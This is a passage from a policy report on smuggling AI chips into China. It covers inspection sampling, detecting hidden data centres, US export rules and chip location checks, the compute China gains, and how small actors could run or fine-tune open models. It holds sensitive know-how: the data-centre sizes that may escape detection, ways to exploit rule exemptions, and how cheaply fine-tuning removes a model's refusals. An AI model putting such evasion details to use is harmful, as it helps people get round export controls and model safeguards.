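BIS could save effort by concentrating on doubtful buyers. If those buyers held 1 million of the 20.2 million chips, finding a loss of 10,000 among that million would again take 229 inspections. Smugglers could then turn to buyers with good reputations, or buy in very small lots. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as such purchases remained a small part of the market. A smuggler with 100 shell companies could collect 800 chips under that exemption.

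### What BIS can afford

BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, nine-tenths of them after shipment, covering all kinds of controlled goods. If it instead checked 1,000 randomly chosen AI chips from today's stock each year, it would have at least a 90% chance of detecting a loss only if about 46,000 or more chips were missing.

Visiting sites takes far more staff time than inspecting chips sent in by post. To complete 4,650 inspections a year, the six export control officers whom Grunewald and Fist counted in East, South and South-East Asia would each have to make 775 visits, or about three every working day. CNAS assumed that inspecting a posted chip would take ten minutes of staff time, so all 4,650 would take less than half of one person's working year.

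CNAS estimated that a programme able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10–12 million, about 5% of BIS's 2023 budget. At CNAS's unit costs, using the full capacity would cost nearly $17 million. Inspecting 30,000 chips would be enough to detect a loss of about 1,550 chips from today's stock in a year. To detect a loss of 100, BIS would need to spend $93 million, around 40% of its 2023 budget, on inspections at CNAS's price of $200 each, not including the cost of hiring more staff.

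A shortage of money therefore doesn't explain why BIS could not look for large losses, though its resources were already stretched. After inflation, its core export-control budget had grown only about 2.5% since 2020, while its duties had grown much faster. CNAS asked Congress to give BIS another $57 million a year, including $45 million to modernise enforcement more generally.

### Finding the data centre

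Chips that have left their registered site have to run somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, examined how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. They were considering a future treaty limiting AI development, but a data centre running smuggled chips would show the same physical signs. They assumed that each H100-equivalent chip (H100e) draws about one kilowatt.

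| Site (H100e) | Power | Visible signs | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Outsiders can find it | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Outsiders can usually find it | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hard to find | Harder still |
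| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |

Satellite images can reveal the larger sites by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but produce about 10 megawatts of heat. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

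The evidence for the 10-megawatt detection limit is thin because it comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Those four drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts, so the test doesn't show whether the classifier would recognise a site of 6 or 8 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. More efficient chips help smugglers fit more computing power under the limit, since a 10-megawatt site could hold B200s equivalent to about 18,000 H100s.

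Scher and Thiergart judged that a state could hide sites of about 5,000 chips. That fits these figures, since such a site would draw less than 10 megawatts.

Electricity records are another way to search, if the power company cooperates, because a data centre uses a lot of power and its use barely changes between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to check one by one. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 100-chip site. Cryptocurrency mines, of which the US has at least 137, also look similar in the records.

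Power records could also expose a faked inspection. The 2,107 servers that Super Micro's compliance staff recorded at Company-1 would have drawn about 25 megawatts if they had been real and running, while dummies draw no power. Malaysia may soon be able to check for this. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

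Sales records give an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, which would limit any hidden cluster to the chips still unaccounted for, on the order of a million.

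This limit is too loose to be of much use, because a million H100s would draw a gigawatt, which would be very hard to conceal. It also isn't strict, because if a company buys servers and secretly passes them on, as Company-1 allegedly did, the records may still list it as the owner.

Documents have revealed much smaller quantities of chips than satellites could detect. Loan papers revealed about 330 GPUs in Shanghai, and purchasing records revealed an order for two H200s at a university in Xi'an. These discoveries depended on somebody naming the chips in a document that outsiders could read. Informants can also reveal sites of any size, but small sites employ fewer people who might talk.

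Most of these methods matter only if the owner fears discovery. A government that tolerates smuggling doesn't need to hide a site from its own police or power company. It can also refuse foreign inspectors and close its airspace, which leaves other countries with satellites, documents and spies. Even a good satellite image of a Chinese data centre can't show whether the chips inside came from smugglers, from Huawei or from Nvidia's licensed sales. The best chance of stopping smuggling to China is therefore before the chips arrive.

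### The November 2026 rule

BIS's newest controls apply at that earlier stage. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November and in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in all five. The rule ends more than two years of licence-free sales to countries such as Singapore, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if exporters report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with an exception for preapproved companies.

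A licence requirement lets an official check the buyer before the chips leave the exporter. The applications could also start the registry that CNAS wanted, at least for these five countries. But smugglers might convince a licensing officer with false leases, which allegedly helped to convince auditors. They could also switch to another country, although the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), but BIS will have to process the extra applications.

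BIS also says that if governments tolerate evasion, it will consider import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status for their countries in the US export control system, and blacklisting the companies and people involved. Singapore and Malaysia have a lot to lose from such measures. China already faces most of them, so the threat gives Beijing little reason to act against smugglers.

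The limit for remote access is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides more than this to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would supply 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days, a little more than half of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

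Splitting a cluster between connected sites does not avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centres together. The rule seems to let a company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators, which would suit separate experiments better than one large training run. Even then, the company could not safely use more than half of any site's computing power remotely, because BIS says that its older controls already cover chips exported for a data centre where a Chinese company does so. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, also makes clear that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed licences since November 2023.

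The new rule also gives exporters a stronger reason to find out where their chips go. Exporters must now obtain information on how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough, BIS will presume the exporter knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight.

Chips that are already installed can come under the rule too. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs a licence if it later starts renting more than the limit to Chinese companies. Those that did so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops, are exempt. An operator could misuse this exemption by declaring a recommender system and letting a customer train a language model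 on the same chips.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

A location check on every chip would avoid the main weakness of sampling, because 100 missing chips would be as easy to notice as 10,000. One design uses the time that a signal takes to reach the chip and return:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
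3. The server checks the signature and measures the delay.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is therefore no more than 750 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A server in Singapore could confirm in this way that a chip was still nearby, whereas a chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because the network may be busy. An owner can also disconnect a chip, so officials would have to follow up on those that stop replying. The check fails completely if somebody extracts the secret key.

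The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, could make such checks compulsory. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or transferred within foreign countries (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The mechanism must, as far as practicable, let officials reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

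Commerce could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site or statements from the companies themselves instead of location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" does not mean random or unannounced, so owners could prepare for an audit. Her objection is sound, and a buyer who can assemble dummy servers before a visit can also sign a false statement. The Act's value against smugglers therefore depends heavily on which option Commerce chooses.

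Congress has not yet passed the Act. Eastland reports that Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence act. The Act's text had changed little, and Congress has passed a defence act every year for the past half-century. If this one becomes law before the end of 2026, Commerce will have until late 2027 to impose the requirement.

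The industry has disputed whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors it, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

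Nvidia's software supports Foster's view. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the company introduced Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor their chips and which can identify which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use the software outside the United States, so that the US government can audit the chips' locations. This requirement would cover a customer like Megaspeed, but it might not cover a company that claimed to be buying servers for its own use, as Company-1 allegedly did.

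MIT Technology Review considers location signals the hardest of the Act's options to evade. It also reports that CSET concluded in September that they would be the cheapest, so cost is not a strong argument against them, either.

The Act would help officials locate diverted chips but not disable them. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would verify its licence before it connects. Chips already in China would presumably keep working, since their owners have no reason to install the new check.

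## Whether smuggled chips let China train frontier models

Smuggled chips could train a frontier model if one company held enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025. In a single cluster, they could supply at least twice the compute that GPT-6 Astra's training run seems to have used in 2026. But the chips are spread among many buyers, and nobody has shown that any one buyer holds more than a small fraction.

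### What one buyer could train

The table shows what a laboratory could train with part of the total, at 40% utilisation. The last column assumes that the laboratory spends a tenth of a year's chip time on its final run, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, and the rest on experiments.

| Chips held | H100e | Every chip on one 90-day run (FLOP) | A tenth of a year's chip time (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
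| 5% of the median estimate | 33,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 66,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 8.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 132,000 | 4.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Super Micro, the $510 million that prosecutors specify | 29,000 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Super Micro, half delivered | 70,500 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Super Micro, all delivered | 141,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ |

With 5% of the chips, a buyer could train a model using as much compute as Llama 3.1-405B took, in an ordinary year of research. With 20%, it could slightly exceed Epoch AI's speculative compute figure for Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025. If it stopped its experiments and used every chip for one training run, it would come close to the compute used for Grok-3. The largest figure in the table is only about half of what Astra's run seems to have used.

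Better training methods reduce the number of chips a buyer needs to match an existing model. The final training run for a model as good as last year's best takes about 5,000 to 54,000 H100s, so 5% of the smuggled chips could be enough for one such run.

The Super Micro servers are the most likely source of such a large share, but prosecutors have not proved that all of them reached China or that a single customer received them all.

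### China's other sources

Nobody publishes a full count of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the US government has a credible secret estimate. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate. The nearly 300,000 H100e in known smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China imported lawfully or made itself, so those two sources supplied about 1.2 million H100e by the end of 2025. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, only slightly more than OpenAI's 1.7 million. Smuggled chips would make up about 20% of China's total at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 57% at the high end.

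China lawfully imported A800s and H800s in the year before October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion that year, according to congressional testimony by CSIS analyst Gregory Allen. China then spent $18 billion on H20s, which provided only about 220,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, at $82,000 each. Hao Global, the Texas smuggling company, paid about $28,000 for each of its GPUs. Even at double that price, a smuggled H100 provided cheaper training compute than lawfully imported H20s. The H20 has fast memory, so it is better value for running trained models than this comparison suggests.

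Chinese chips are a growing part of the supply. Suppliers shipped 2.008 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC reported by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia shipped 678,000 of them (34%) and Huawei 572,000 (28%), with Alibaba's chip unit third at 7%. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% in a year, while Huawei's had risen from just over 300,000.

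The IDC data can't confirm or refute the smuggling estimates. Nvidia's 34% is a share of chips, not of computing power, and IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. Licensed H200s explain little of Nvidia's total, because Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have entered mainland China since December 2025. Weaker chips could account for much of the rest. If smugglers kept up the pace that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, they brought in about 140,000 chips in the half-year. That would be a fifth of Nvidia's total if IDC counted them all.

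Huawei's 572,000 chips are also hard to convert into H100e without knowing which chip models they were. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists the upcoming Ascend 950DT at one petaflop on 8-bit numbers, about half the speed of an H100. If the chips Huawei shipped averaged the same speed, they added about 286,000 H100e in six months, while smuggling added an average of 240,000 per half-year in 2025.

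Chinese developers may still prefer smuggled Western chips to domestic ones. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. It predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. US controls on chipmaking equipment also make it more expensive for China to produce its own chips in very large numbers.

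Chinese companies could be renting more chips abroad than they get from all these sources, but the number is unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. Even the low figure is as large as Epoch AI's median for smuggling, though it is an estimate of possible rentals, not a count of actual ones.

Some leading developers depend on computing power rented abroad. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers, according to sources cited by Reuters in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times). One source said that the capacity available in China could not replace what Moonshot rents abroad. If it lost all foreign access, Moonshot would expect to release a major model every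 12 months or more, instead of every six. It has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. At the $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, that sum would have rented 5,700 to 11,400 GPUs for a year, though Blackwells probably cost more.

### What smuggled chips add

Smuggling alone would be a poor way to supply a country that wants several frontier laboratories. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google-designed AI chips (TPUs) equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is three times the median estimate for two years of smuggling into China. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so smuggling would have to grow as fast to keep its share.

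As an addition to China's other chips, smuggled chips are more valuable than their share of the total suggests. About half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which sellers could not legally ship to China. A developer can use Blackwells for its largest training runs and serve users with H20s and Chinese chips. IDC's figures are consistent with this division, because shipments of non-GPU chips, many of them designed to run finished models, rose nearly 80% in a year. Developers can also keep using smuggled chips in China if a US rule ends their access to chips rented abroad.

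### The DeepSeek allegations

The best-known report of a Chinese laboratory training on smuggled chips concerns DeepSeek. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025) cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who said the company was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwells. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers in South-East Asian data centres, where they were legal. Dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, got them through customs under false pretences and rebuilt them in China. The servers were reportedly small, with eight chips each.

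*DeepSeek accused of using smuggled Nvidia chips* reports that Nvidia called the scheme "farfetched" and said, "We haven't seen any substantiation or received tips". A lack of tips is weak evidence against it, since the dealers allegedly moved the servers only after the inspections. The scheme also seems less far-fetched now that prosecutors have described dummy servers in the Super Micro case and Jensen Huang has acknowledged smuggling under oath, though neither the case nor his testimony establishes anything about DeepSeek.

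In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim to Reuters, saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that the US expected it to remove technical signs of American chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) notes that the official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. The official may have had separate intelligence or heard the same accounts as The Information. The Blackwell traces that Unemployment Labs found in a DeepSeek model independently support the claim about the type of chip, but not the claim about its location.

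If "several thousand" means 3,000 to 5,000 B200s, DeepSeek would have had 7,500 to 12,500 H100e from this source. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they would supply 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is between the training compute of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B. They would be at most 2% of Epoch AI's median for all smuggled chips and 5% of what OpenAI seems to have used for Astra. If the allegation is true, smuggled chips can support a competitive Chinese model, though this wouldn't be evidence that a Chinese laboratory can match the largest American training runs.

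Suspicion about DeepSeek's chips began with its earlier models. Allen questions DeepSeek's claim to have used only H800s, pointing out that a Chinese company with H100s would have a reason to hide them, because no one could lawfully sell it any. But that motive doesn't show that DeepSeek had H100s. DeepSeek's reported hardware is enough for V3's final training run, and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in 2021, before the US restricted them, according to Bergen, in *China's DeepSeek uses banned Nvidia chips for AI model*.

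DeepSeek has complained of a chip shortage. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. The December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower world knowledge partly to using less training compute than leading closed models. These statements are compatible with the smuggling allegation, because a company hiding smuggled chips might claim a shortage, and a real shortage would be a reason to buy on the black market.

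### Hardware in Chinese data centres

Records of equipment in China also point to clusters of thousands of GPUs. The Shanghai loan papers reported by The Straits Times, which include the Blackwell rack, cover only about 330 GPUs, but central-bank records suggest a larger stock. According to Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), companies linked to Megaspeed's former head raised money against up to 764 servers and modules, many of them at a Shanghai data centre, and $31 million of networking equipment. The central-bank records don't name banned chips or show when the equipment entered China.

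One entry helps identify the chips. It lists 128 servers with 1,024 GPUs and a total speed of 989 petaflops, or 0.97 petaflops per GPU. That is almost exactly the 16-bit peak of an H100, H200 or H800, and more than six times that of an H20. The GPUs could still be H800s that were imported legally before October 2023. If all 764 units were similar eight-GPU servers, they would hold about 6,100 GPUs. If linked together, those GPUs could match GPT-4's training compute in about 100 days.

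AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026) reports that Reuters found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion planned around restricted Nvidia chips. One in Inner Mongolia would use 625 H200 servers, or about 5,000 GPUs, and one in Gansu would use about 3,072 GPUs, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia-Powered AI Data Centres Surge in China Despite US Export Controls*. The Gansu documents don't show whether the chips arrived. Quartz describes earlier plans for more than 115,000 restricted chips at about three dozen sites in western China, an average of about 3,200 each. A state or company could try to connect such sites, but none of these records shows a single cluster large enough for a training run like Grok 4's.

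### How far behind Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed much like GPT-5 (CAISI (2026)). CAISI gave the models problems in five areas, including hacking, software and mathematics. It then fitted a statistical model that estimates each problem's difficulty and each AI model's ability together:

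probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a problem, so GPT-5.5's odds on a given problem were about 12 times as high. The gap was much smaller in mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the tests, than in hacking, where it solved 32% of a set of problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71%.

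The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* interpreted CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap. CAISI does not say in its text that the gap is widening, and it puts the usual American lead at roughly eight months. CAISI is an American agency and may not be neutral, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek estimated the gap at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

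In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to close the gap with American models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best of them at building web pages and other visible parts of software. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's general index but had fallen to ninth by mid-September.

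Kimi K3 compared less well on tests of hacking skill. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the leading American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about half the cases (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

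The gap also appears to have narrowed. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The open models it tested were Chinese. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap on LiveBench, a general benchmark, at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). But a difference in scores is a poor measure of how many months China is behind, because it shrinks when both countries' models approach the top of a test.

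By late November the American lead had probably grown again. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could reach nine months. The best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, but these scores aren't comparable with July's because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests. Most of the estimates fall between four and eight months, with no steady trend. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also finds that Chinese models have stayed months behind despite repeated claims that they were catching up.

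### How much of the gap depends on smuggling

Some people conclude from this lead that the controls work despite smuggling, since Chinese developers have obtained hundreds of thousands of restricted chips and are still behind. Others conclude that the controls would have produced a much larger lead without smuggling. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025) takes a position close to the second view, that smuggling has probably undermined the controls significantly. The two views are compatible, because the first compares the present with a world without controls and the second compares it with a world without smuggling.

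A rough calculation shows what smuggling might be worth in months. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year. If better methods also make each operation three times as useful, the two together improve the frontier 15-fold a year. A developer that loses a share s of its training compute then falls back by:

months lost = 12 × ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ ln 15

| Smuggled share of a developer's training compute | Months lost without it |
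|---|---|
| One-third | 1.8 |
| Half | 3.1 |
| Three-quarters | 6.1 |
| Nine-tenths | 10.2 |

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers learn new methods as quickly as American ones and otherwise differ only in computing power. If methods did not improve, the losses would be about two-thirds larger. By the same calculation, the roughly tenfold difference in compute between leading American companies and many Chinese ones implies a gap of about ten months, somewhat more than most tests find. Distillation from American models could partly explain why the tests find a smaller gap.

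If smuggled chips, which make up one-third of China's computing power, were spread evenly across its laboratories, they would put those laboratories about two months ahead of where they would otherwise be. An eight-month gap would then be ten months without them, which supports the view that controls work despite smuggling. But a laboratory that trains mostly on smuggled Blackwells could be six months or more ahead of where it would be without them. Deciding between the two views requires knowing which chips the leading laboratories train on, which the national total doesn't show. Serial numbers from a large training cluster would be the best evidence.

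The restrictions on foreign rentals will provide a partial test in 2027. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, while DeepSeek and Z.ai have been adapting their systems to Huawei's chips, according to Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If DeepSeek keeps pace after the rentals end and Moonshot doesn't, chips inside China probably explain the gap, though those chips could be Huawei's or smuggled. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls models trained entirely on Chinese chips "the real benchmark". If such a model were no further behind the frontier than today's Chinese models, it would be strong evidence that Chinese developers can do without smuggling.

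American companies are making distillation harder at the same time, which complicates the test. Reuters' sources partly blame these safeguards for the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. Chan expects the safeguards to slow minor updates first, whereas a chip shortage should mainly delay the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. The effect of smuggling would be clearest at a developer that neither rents chips abroad nor relies on distillation. If its flagship models are delayed after the black-market supply runs out, smuggled chips were probably keeping it close to the frontier.

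## What smaller states and non-state groups could do

A smaller state or an armed group can benefit from smuggled chips without training a frontier model. It can download an open-weight model and run it on a single server. The developer has already trained the model on trillions of tokens, so the new user needs computing power only for the tokens the model reads or writes.

### Running someone else's model

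Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they take up about 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them (640 gigabytes) can hold the whole model. Rounding parameters to 4 bits can make a model less accurate, but Moonshot trained a later version of K2 to work at that precision.

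K2 uses only 32 billion of its parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes 64 billion operations. Eight H100s at 40% utilisation could therefore process about 50,000 tokens of input a second, or more than four million 1,000-token documents a day. Generating text is slower, because the model produces one token at a time and the chips have to fetch parameters from memory at every step.

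An AI agent also needs memory for the text it is working on. K2 and DeepSeek-V3 store about 70 kilobytes per token, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of files and notes takes up about 7 gigabytes. The table shows how many such agents fit beside one copy of the model. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives the B300's memory as 288 gigabytes.

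| Server | Total memory | Free after loading the model | Agents per server | GPUs for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | 140 GB | 20 | 4,000 |
| 8 H200s | 1,128 GB | 628 GB | 89 | 900 |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | 1,804 GB | 257 | 310 |

These are upper limits for each server, because the software also needs some memory and agents slow down when many share the same chips. An operator who links the servers can fit more agents per server, because each no longer has to hold a full copy of the model. That could bring the H100 figure down to around 1,000. The estimate of 190 GPUs for 10,000 agents is lower still because it is based on DeepSeek's own traffic, where the average text was only about 5,000 tokens long.

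Running a million agents working with long texts would take about 31,000 B300 chips. Of the known smuggling cases, only Super Micro and Megaspeed involve that many chips. So a small actor can easily run a strong model, but far fewer copies of it than a large company can.

Nvidia has argued that a few dozen second-hand GPUs would not power advanced military AI systems, according to Thubron. Three H200 servers, with 24 GPUs in total, could run about 270 agents on long texts. Those agents would be useful to an intelligence office or a hacking team, but far too few to monitor a whole country's communications.

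A buyer can also use workstation cards instead of data-centre chips. Thubron reports in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that the RTX 6000 Pro, which has 96 gigabytes of memory, sells for up to about $18,000 in China. Six cards could hold K2 and would cost about $108,000 at that price. They would run it more slowly than a data-centre server, with room for perhaps ten agents.

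### Adapting, copying or stealing a model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on new examples, such as military reports or computer code. In the least demanding version, the developer leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Fine-tuning K2 on 100 million tokens would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by the usual formula. Eight H100s could do that in under two hours at 40% utilisation, or in about seven hours at 10%.

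Adjusting all of the parameters takes much more memory, though no more arithmetic per token. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model needs 16,000 gigabytes, or 25 servers of H100s. NDTV Profit's *Chinese Military University Is On US Blacklist Since 2001* reports that the cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an rented servers with eight H200s each for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Servers of that size suit the method that needs less memory, or adjusting all the parameters of a much smaller model.

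Fine-tuning can also weaken the refusals that a developer trained into a model. The developer can't do much about it, because it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Training on another model's outputs (distillation) takes more computing power, but still not much. DeepSeek made its smaller reasoning models by training existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. If each example had 5,000 tokens and a 32-billion-parameter model was trained on all of them twice, the training took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in less than a week. Copying a closed model this way also requires access to it, and its owner can block accounts that send suspiciously many queries.

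A group that stole a closed model's parameters would get the model's full abilities without having to train it. The parameters would fit on an ordinary disk, and the number of chips needed to run the model depends on its size, not on what it cost to train. The group might still have to rebuild some of the software that the owner uses to run it. The copy would also become outdated, and the group would need another theft to match the next model.

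Open-weight models reduce the reward for stealing closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that they trail the best closed models by four months. Even with a nine-month lag, the longest recently suggested for Chinese models, a group that downloads the best open-weight model in December 2026 would have one roughly as capable as those the leading American companies had in March. This depends on a few companies, mostly Chinese, continuing to give their best models away.

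### What the chips cost

In 2023 CNAS assumed that a controlled chip cost $40,000. Resellers can charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, so a smuggled H100 would cost $60,000 to $80,000. The markup on the newest chips has since grown much larger.

| Date | Eight-GPU B300 server in China | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | $29,000 |
| April 2026 | About $1 million | $50,000 |
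| September 2026 | $2 million | $100,000 |
| November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $150,000–170,000 |

The Standard reported the first two prices and attributes the rise partly to suppliers' fear after Super Micro's co-founder was arrested in March. The other two come from Shenzhen traders who spoke to the Washington Post, as summarised in The Insider's *WP*. A similar server costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States, so the November price is a five- to sixfold markup (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

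The November figures are asking prices, and one trader told the Post that demand is very low above a certain price. Older chips are much cheaper. Northwestern Polytechnical's management school paid about $123,000 for two H200s in October, or $61,500 each. That is close to the bottom of the range based on the CNAS price, so the range still seems reasonable for a buyer who doesn't need Blackwells.

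| H100e | H100s at $60,000–80,000 | B300s at the November price | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $6–8 million | $15–17 million | $0.1 million |
| 1,000 | $60–80 million | $150–170 million | $1 million |
| 10,000 | $600–800 million | $1.5–1.7 billion | $10 million |
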